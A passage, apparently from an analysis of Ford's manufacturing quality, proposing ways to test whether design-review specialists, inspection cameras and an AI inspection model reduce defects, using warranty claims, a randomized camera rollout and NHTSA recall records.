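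There are also only ten Ford models to compare in J.D. Power's 2026 results, so one bad supplier could distort a whole row of the table. Comparing individual parts would give Ford thousands of cases. If the specialists are responsible for the improvement, claims for parts that crack or wear out should fall most in the designs they reviewed. If the cameras are responsible, claims for loose connectors and missing clips should fall most at the stations with cameras.

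Ford could run an experiment with the cameras. When it installs 40 new systems, it could choose 20 at random to record faults for a month without alerting anyone, as long as the faults aren't dangerous and somebody repairs them at the end of the line. To test whether specialists improve the AI, it could take an old version of an inspection model and a version they helped train, and test both on the same set of good and faulty parts.

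Outsiders will have to wait for recall records to judge whether the weekly reviews work, because few vehicles that went through them from the first drawing are on the road yet. If the reviews work, design faults should be rarer in those vehicles. The useful comparison is between model years at the same age, such as recalls of 2022 and 2028 models within two years of sale. NHTSA's files describe the cause of each recall, so anyone could count design faults separately from assembly and software faults.
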